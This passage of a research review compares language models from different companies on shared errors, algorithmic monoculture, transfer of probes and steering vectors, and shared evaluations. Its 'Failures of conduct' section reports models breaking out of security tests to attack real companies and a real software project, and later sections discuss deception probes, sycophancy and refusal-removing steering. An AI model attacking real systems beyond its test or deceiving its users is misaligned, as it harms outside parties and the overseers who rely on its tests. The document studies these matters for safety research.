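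Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work found among human forecasters. However, the models' figures make them look more alike than they are, because the same outcome enters every model's error and a surprise moves all the errors in the same direction. Suppose two models forecast events that happen half the time, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

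Not all of the shared error was bad luck, though. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and the site's combined human forecast had about half the best model's squared error. Across five topics, Spiro also found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT launched. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, which companies largely share, but five topics are too few to confirm that.

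### Models released in 2026

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers. Each model picked the better answer in 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For five small open-weight models, which averaged 66% accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

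Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models and found that coming from the same company made no visible difference. The Gemini models' errors had an average correlation of 0.40 with one another, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different companies. The average was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight one, so similar ability seems to matter more here than a shared maker. They also trained three small models with a form of reinforcement learning on preferences, which slightly lowered the correlation of their errors, from 0.174 to 0.153. This small experiment provides no evidence that such training causes the leading models' shared errors.

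*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that errors were modestly more correlated within companies than between them, among 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, the correlation was 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

In specialised fields, the overlap can be larger. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about share prices and tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.96.

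In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two most accurate models shared the fewest mistakes, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. The paper measured how far models' answers deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini deviated least, and their patterns of deviation were almost uncorrelated (0.12). A group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The relation between accuracy and shared error can therefore depend on the task.

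### Hard questions and wrong labels

Models can get the same questions wrong just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated within each half. Each model is wrong on 25% of the whole test, so if difficulty made no difference, both would be wrong on 6.25% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 10.25%, which gives an error correlation of 0.21.

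Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, repeated the leaderboard comparisons with an allowance for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as its own item, so the method could also allow for a wrong option that is unusually tempting. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

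This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. OpenAI's models looked increasingly alike as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. If every model in a comparison has the same weakness, the method attributes the resulting mistakes to the difficulty of the questions.

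Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough allowance for causes of agreement can account for any pattern of shared errors, so the analyst has to decide which causes to set aside. They did not conclude whether there is a monoculture on Helm. On HuggingFace, a richer analysis found two clusters of models that seemed to match their developers, so they concluded that some monoculture exists there.

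One way to avoid the circularity is to measure difficulty without the models under test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their disagreement indicated its difficulty. Nine models from seven companies reached 72% accuracy by majority vote, but Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or up to about a third in a finer analysis across three datasets. All nine models failed on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Questions that people also find hard therefore don't account for most of these shared failures.

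Hossain and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how well small open-weight models answered it. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among leading models' errors, which went from 0.465 to 0.467. Questions that are hard only for strong models could still explain the correlation.

Wrong labels could also produce this pattern. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 4% of pairs, and three judges each make real mistakes on 4%, independently of one another. Each judge would seem to be about 92% accurate, like the three in Hossain and colleagues' test. Whenever the key was wrong, all three would usually be marked wrong together, and their errors would correlate at about 0.46. As models improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so error correlation could rise with accuracy even if real mistakes stayed unrelated. Hossain and colleagues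 found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly moved the correlation, but they checked this on small judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and bad labels matter much less for such judges.

These objections matter less to someone who just wants a second opinion, who gains little if both models fail on the same hard question, whatever the reason. But to find out whether shared training data makes models fail together, researchers first have to rule out difficulty and bad labels, and no study has fully done so for the leading models.

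### Failures of conduct

Different companies' models can also misbehave in the same way. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

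The incidents may be similar because the companies ran similar tests. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. If testers ask a model to break into computers, tell it that none of them are real and leave a route to real ones open, very different models might all take that route. The incidents would then be better evidence of how companies run security tests than of how alike their models are.

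Anthropic attributed its own incidents to its models' behavior as well as the set-up. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) offers firmer evidence of such a disposition. The institute replayed a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

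That experiment covers only one company. A shared disposition is plausible, because reinforcement learning in every laboratory rewards models for finishing tasks, even if the tasks are private. To test for it, someone would have to put several companies' models through the same scenario in a properly sealed environment and vary what they are told about the target. If attacks fell sharply in every model told the target was real, the original set-up would explain much of the behaviour. If they continued at similar rates, a shared disposition would be more likely, unless the models didn't believe what they were told. Reports of incidents omit the runs in which a model could have left the test but didn't, so the tester would have to count those too.

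Different companies' models may also share a weakness to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules. If so, an attack developed against one model could work on others.

### What variety would buy

The value of extra models depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose that *n* models each have error rate *p*, and that every pair has error correlation *r*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of models that are right as

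[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For *m* independent models, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

| Error correlation | Three models | Ten models | Limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

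If private data lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.40, ten models would be worth about one more independent model than before. A much larger gain would require correlations near the low end of the range reported for human forecasters. Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions, because weaker models can outvote stronger ones. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached on their own. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Chen found that when models were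 about equally good, combining different ones beat combining repeated answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

The effective number also can't predict how often all the models fail at once. For example, two panels might each consist of models A, B and C and answer four questions.

| Question | Models that fail in the first panel | Models that fail in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
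| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both panels, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one, so every error correlation is zero and the effective number is three. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second panel and on none in the first.

Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations between models predicted that this would happen on only about 2.1%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared failures, because in a large group some model is likely to guess right. Chen also gave the same models 79 science questions, once with answer options and once without. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but all the models failed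 on 10 of the questions when they had to write their own answers.

Accuracy can also matter more than variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

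For example, if two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representations to predict whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

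Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more if they and the weaker models had initially made different mistakes. The weaker model could then supply some knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

### A shared algorithm in a hiring market

Relying on one model can do harm even when that model is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own reviewer or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

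In an invented example, one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A reviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table shows how likely each firm is to hire her.

| Choice of method | First firm | Second firm | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
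| Both use their own reviewers | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, both do worse than if they had kept their own reviewers. When the algorithm ranks the excellent applicant last, both firms pass her over. With separate reviewers, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's reviewers judge her independently and rank her above the other remaining applicant 70% of the time. The chance that either firm hires her is therefore 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%.

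Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent lists disagree about who is best, the first person on either list must on average be better than the second. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better, on average, when the rival is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off.

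The harm has limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine many independent assessments, and so match the results of separate algorithms or beat them by using the same information more efficiently. The results depend on how much independent information goes into the decisions, and a single supplier could in principle provide plenty.

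Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using the scores that 20 language models gave to real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would be rejected by all 20. When each firm used a different model, about 20% were. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since all the firms would interview the same people. The 20 models therefore gave applicants roughly as many separate chances as five or six independent firms would. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

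The simulation also showed why firms might accept some monoculture. When each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst if they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each company rather than the most varied set, because the latest models' greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors. When all firms used the same model, applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the people it ranked highly could choose among several offers.

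### More separate faults to find

Unshared data should make simultaneous failures rarer when the failures come from gaps in the data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes these failures from ones caused by randomness in training. A second model trained on the same data may avoid a mistake caused by an unlucky random seed, but retraining on the same data won't help if it contains no example of some rare case.

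Suppose one business record in 1,000 shows a rare kind of fraud, and a model can recognise this fraud only if it has seen an example. A random sample of 1,000 records contains no example about 37% of the time. Five companies could all train on the same sample, or each could collect its own.

| | One shared sample | Five separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| All five models miss the fraud | 37% | 0.7% |
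| At least one model misses it | 37% | 90% |

Separate data nearly eliminates the chance that every model misses the fraud, but makes it much more likely that at least one does. A tester who finds the fault in one model can warn all five companies if they share data, but must examine every model if they don't, because a clean result for one is little evidence that the next will catch the fraud. If the companies pooled their 5,000 records, the chance that any model missed the fraud would be only 0.7%, although the models would still share any other faults in the data.

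The calculation assumes that all five samples come from the same population. If one company bought mostly bank records and another mostly hospital records, their models' blind spots would be more predictable, and a customer could pick models that each catch what the other misses. A customer who picks a single model without knowing its blind spots gains nothing from the variety. In the example, that model misses the fraud 37% of the time whether or not the companies share their data.

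## Do interpretability tools carry over between models?

Tests can show that a model gives wrong or dishonest answers, but they often can't show why. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons in a model's internal representations. They usually develop their tools on one model at a time, so how well the results apply to other companies' models depends on how similar the models are internally.

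### Four tools

A probe reads a concept from a model's representation. To build one, researchers collect two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and record the representation *h* of each text at one layer. They then look for a list of weights *w* that makes the score *w* · *h*, the sum of each number in *h* times its weight, high for one kind of text and low for the other. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

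Researchers can change what a model does by adding a steering vector to its internal representation *h* as it runs. This turns *h* into *h* + *av*, where *v* is the vector and *a* sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average representation of one kind of text minus the average for another kind. For example, researchers can subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction makes many chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them answer harmful ones.

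The best probe for a concept may be a poor steering vector. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. True statements average 2 points higher than false ones on the first number and 1 point higher on the second, but the first number varies much more within each kind of statement (variance 4) than the second does (variance 0.25). If the two numbers vary independently, the standard formula for the probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The probe therefore relies mostly on the second number, while the difference between the averages points mostly along the first. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap between the two directions in three real models. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% as much effect as steering with the difference between averages.

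Sparse autoencoders produce a dictionary of features without anyone choosing a concept first. Vetter and colleagues used them to compare well-behaved and badly behaved models. A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models by running the same text through both. Each feature gets a vector in each model, and a feature belongs to only one model if its vector in the other has zero length.

### Method, tool and finding

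Three different things might carry over from one model to another, and each requires a different kind of likeness.

| What carries over | Example | What the models must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Researchers repeat the recipe for a truth probe in a second model and get a working probe | Both represent the concept in a form that the recipe can pick up |
| Trained tool | The first model's probe works in the second model after a conversion | Their representations correspond closely enough to convert one into the other |
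| Finding | A single direction controls refusal in both models | The same internal cause produces the behaviour |

Among interpretability tools, methods have the best record of carrying over between models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that the same steering method could switch models from four families between English and Chinese. The layers where it worked best differed substantially, so a method may need adjusting for each model.

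Whether a tool works on a second model is a separate question from whether a finding about the first model holds there. A probe may correctly read information that the second model never uses to choose an answer. Both models may also work in the same way, yet the tool may fail on the second because nobody has a good conversion between their representations.

### Translation without matching texts

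In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a conversion doesn't require text that both models have processed. They worked with embedding models, which Patel and colleagues used to compare chatbots' answers. The five models in their main comparison had between 109 and 278 million parameters and were trained on different data. For each pair, they gave one model a million short passages and the other a million different ones. They then trained a translator to make the first model's embeddings look like the second's while preserving the distances between texts and allowing accurate translation back.

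The researchers tested each translator by checking whether a translated embedding was closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to its embeddings of 8,191 other texts. For the 14 pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the translated embedding was closest to the correct match 82 to 100% of the time. The other six pairs are weaker evidence because their three models were all built on Google's BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation.

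The translators were trained on Wikipedia answers and questions about them. On hospital records, success fell from 95% to 8% for one pair (Granite to GTE) and from 84% to 1% for another (GTR to E5). The translated embeddings' average cosine similarity to the correct ones hardly changed, so they still pointed in roughly the right direction. But they lost the detail that distinguishes one patient's record from another's. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that models match on broad categories but not on closest neighbours. Like hospital records, private data is often specialised, so a translator trained on public text may fail where companies' data differ most.

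### Moving probes and steering vectors

Chatbots' representations also allow conversion. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried three tools between 11 open-weight models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same texts through two models and fitted a linear map from one set of representations to the other. They then converted the first model's tool and compared it with a tool built in the second model. Their score was

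*R* = (*E*_carried − *E*_none) / (*E*_own − *E*_none),

where each *E* is the size of the effect with the carried tool, with the model's own tool, or with no tool. If a model's own refusal vector makes it refuse 80% of harmless requests, a carried one makes it refuse 60%, and it normally refuses none, *R* is 75%.

When the researchers fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions, refusal vectors carried from one model to another had 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's training texts raised this to 102%, while random directions stayed at 1% or less. A vector from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter model as the larger model's own vector. When the researchers fitted the map only on school mathematics problems, carried vectors had 2% of the effect of the receiving model's own.

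Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage. Their fitting method penalises large weights, and the penalty has a strength *λ*. Suppose the tool points along one of the main directions in which the training texts vary, and the total squared variation along it is *s*. The map then keeps

*s* / (*s* + *λ*)

of the tool. If *s* is nine times *λ*, the map keeps 90%, and if *s* is a ninth of *λ*, it keeps 10%. A map fitted on arithmetic has seen almost no variation between harmful and harmless requests, so it loses a refusal vector almost entirely. The calculation assumes that the two models' representations correspond linearly in the region where the tool works. No choice of training texts would help if they didn't.

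These 16 pairs of requests were also enough to build a refusal vector directly in the second model, with 97% of the full effect. Carrying the vector over therefore saves little work, but its success is evidence that refusal works similarly in both models. Carrying a tool over is more useful when labels are scarce. A carried-over tool for recognising correct answers to science questions did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the second model.

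Sadeghi and Becker used only Wikipedia text to fit their maps between models. When transferred among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance and steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, although the Wikipedia text's poor coverage may account for part of the loss.

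Other attempts have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment by Syed in which a misalignment direction, carried between four model families, changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. Coverage might explain that failure too, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't test any misalignment directions themselves. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a test by Agarwal in which carried vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the baseline. The models' own vectors reached only 68.0%, so the test could hardly distinguish good transfer from bad.

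### Properties of the text and properties of the model

Whether a probe carries over also depends on what it detects. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families using 600 unlabelled sentences. Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, kept 94 to 99.5% of their above-chance performance.

Probes for sycophancy, which had to predict whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion, did much worse. A standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.82 in models it was built for and 0.62 in others. A simpler probe, based on the difference between averages, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because different prompts made the models change their answers. Whether a prompt is unsafe doesn't depend on the model, but a prompt that makes one company's model sycophantic may not have that effect on another's.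 If private post-training data makes companies' models behave less alike, these probes would transfer less well even if the models' representations still corresponded perfectly.

### Shared dictionaries of features

Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can disagree on most of their features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' representations as four separate dictionaries did. A shared feature's activity was also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the activity of the best-matched features from separate dictionaries. Training explicitly rewarded some of this agreement, so the result shows that a common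 dictionary is possible, but not that each model would produce it independently.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a dictionary of 32,768 features built from four model families and then applied to an OLMo model without retraining. For each of 590 features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated it most in different models. The typical overlap was 0.569, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 inputs with that overlap share about 73. A feature is therefore similar enough across models to keep the same label, but it doesn't respond identically in each.

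An existing dictionary of features is harder to transfer between models than a single direction, such as a probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a linear map to transfer a probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Dictionaries needed further training after conversion.

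### Does shared information drive the answers?

The evidence so far mostly concerns what models represent. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that models represent problems similarly but reason about them differently. They tested 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Most of their results come from 14 of the models.

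One study located the layer in each model where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and called this the decision point. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it. The study concludes that interpretability findings about how models process input should carry over between models, but findings about how they reach answers probably won't.

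The size of that drop is uncertain because Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. One possible reason is that the decision point comes at different depths in different models. They also found that untrained models had more similar representations (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which they take as a sign that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Raw CKA can also be high for reasons unrelated to shared concepts, so a high score before the decision point is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

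Usama and Chang next trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly and tested them on other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. This result is weak, but the task resembles predicting sycophancy, because models differ in which questions they get right. Armstrong and colleagues' tool instead recognises a correct answer, which is a property of the text, and it kept 88 to 98% of its benefit when the map covered the right kind of text.

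Finally, Usama and Chang removed the information about correctness from the models' representations to see whether their answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of the answers changed, or about one of at most 70. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed. The larger test supports the conclusion that models hardly use this information, though the method could have missed information stored in a more complicated form. A model might also represent how likely it is to be right without using that to choose its answer.

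Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found much more similarity on the output side. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how 23 language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, arrange these directions. Average similarity (CKA) between model families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained output weights, the average was 0.57, so training made the models more alike on this measure.

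The directions also worked in other models. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the direction for one object from the direction for another in a language model, rotated the result into a model that describes images, and added it to one half of a picture. In 92% of tests, the image model reported the second object in that half.

These results concern single words and average effects, so they don't refute Usama and Chang. Two models could link internal states to words in similar ways and still solve a science problem by different steps. Tools that detect or insert a concept are therefore more likely to carry over between models than an account of how a model reasons.

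### Features found in only one model

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a shared feature helps them reconstruct two models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the crosscoder's feature dictionary for each model and prevented those features from helping to reconstruct the other.

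When researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up produced something like propaganda, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that made it refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known to look for.

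As a check that didn't depend on the crosscoder, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to convert each feature into the other model. None had a similar effect there. Llama may still know about the Chinese Communist Party's positions but represent them differently. The researchers make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data in general.

Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some results also depended on the random seed. The broad Qwen feature appeared in all three runs with the main settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. The researchers chose how much of the dictionary to reserve, 5% in the main comparisons, so the number of exclusive features can't measure how different two models are. Researchers can use crosscoders to find possible differences,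 but they have to confirm each one by other means.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed models, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that these models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen and hope that the results also hold for Claude, GPT and Gemini.

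Inferring that a finding from an open-weight model also holds in a closed one requires two premises. The finding must be true of the open-weight model, and the closed model must be alike in the relevant respect. Careful work on open-weight models can establish only the first. As private data takes a larger part in training, the second becomes less safe to assume, even if every method would still work on the closed model. Divergence would therefore hamper outsiders much more than the company that owns the closed model, which can repeat the method on it.

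Outsiders can check part of the second premise if a closed model reveals the probabilities of its answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", and how much this changed when they removed one sentence at a time. Between an open-weight model and a closed one, the typical squared correlation was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that agree on an answer may therefore rely on different parts of the text.

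Some of this gap arises because models that know the right answers agree on them even if their reasons differ. Across all pairs, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers grouped questions by correct answer and analyzed each group separately. But agreement about the effects of removing text fell to 0.17 when they removed single words instead of sentences.

Attention, meaning how much weight a model gives each part of the text, was the most accessible internal similarity but the least informative. Open-weight models had very similar attention (0.90), yet one model's attention was almost no help in predicting which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002).

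A stand-in model can be more reliable on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the first group, random guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. Outsiders couldn't run even this test on the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't reveal any probabilities.

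### An example: a deception probe

An auditor who trains a deception probe on an open-weight Llama model may be able to use it on another company's assistant. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes trained on one model family and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. But most of the lies came from role-play, and an assistant that lies to hide a mistake may differ from one asked to play a liar.

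The auditor should first test the probe on other kinds of lies in the original model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on prompts that instruct a model to lie detected spontaneous lies with 87% accuracy at layer 35, but did no better than guessing (50%) at layers 20 and 25. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) provides a suitable design, which trains probes on role-played deception and tests them on lies about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance.

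To move the probe, the auditor needs the assistant's representations of the same texts that the Llama model processed. These texts should include honest and deceptive answers from the field where the assistant will be used, because a map fitted on general text may not cover such answers.

The auditor then needs examples of the assistant's own lies, which must be separated from its mistakes. One way is to ask for a fact in a neutral setting, ask again in a setting that rewards concealing it, and keep the cases where only the second answer is false. Lies collected from Llama can't replace these examples, because the two models may lie in different situations.

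With these examples, the auditor can also build a new probe directly in the assistant and compare the two on fresh cases.

| Carried probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The trained tool and the method both carry over |
| Fails | Works | The method carries over, but the conversion is poor or the models represent deception differently |
| Works | Fails | There were too few examples to train the new probe |
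| Fails | Fails | The layer or examples are unsuitable, or the assistant doesn't represent deception in a form that a probe can read |

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and the probe catches 95 of them while flagging 1% of the honest answers. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If every score were higher by the same small amount in the assistant, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold might flag 5% of honest answers. The probe would then raise 4,995 false alarms and at least 95 correct ones, so about 98% of the alarms would be false. Alpman and Altun found that thresholds set on unrelated harmless text caused more false alarms on safe prompts in another test, so the auditor should reset the threshold using honest answers from the assistant's ordinary work.

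These checks would show that the probe detects lies, but not that it detects what causes them. To test that, the auditor would have to steer the assistant away from deception and see whether it lied less often than after a random change of the same size. The difference between the average representations of lies and honest answers would probably be a better steering vector than the probe.

If the assistant is closed, the auditor can complete only the tests on Llama. The company could run the others without releasing its weights by processing the auditor's texts, fitting the map and returning the probe's scores. The company would have to repeat these tests after each major round of training, because a new version may lie in different situations even if the old probe still reads its representations correctly.

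## What shared evaluations can measure when models differ

Few outsiders can examine a closed model's internals, so most comparisons between companies' models rely on evaluations. An evaluation consists of a sample of situations and a rule for scoring what a model does in them. Anyone who compares two models' scores assumes that a given score means the same thing for both.

### What a score assumes

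Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance. Suppose a test measures an ability *θ*, and *g* is the group that a test-taker belongs to. A test item is invariant if

*P*(right | *θ*, *g*) = *P*(right | *θ*).

In other words, test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting the item right, whatever their group. The groups might be French and German speakers, or models from different companies.

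An invented bookkeeping test shows what can go wrong. It has 50 routine entries and 50 exceptions to the usual rules.

| | Routine entries right | Exceptions right | Score | Score if the test had 20 routine entries and 80 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 52% |
| Model B | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70% | 76% |

If the test measured one ability and the models had equal amounts of it, they would do about equally well on the exceptions. Chance would make them miss some different items, but a gap of 20 against 40 is far too large to be due to chance. Either the test mixes two skills, or something in A's training makes exceptions harder for it than for other models of the same ability. The tie at 70% depends on the test's particular mix of items.

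### One general factor and a leftover pattern

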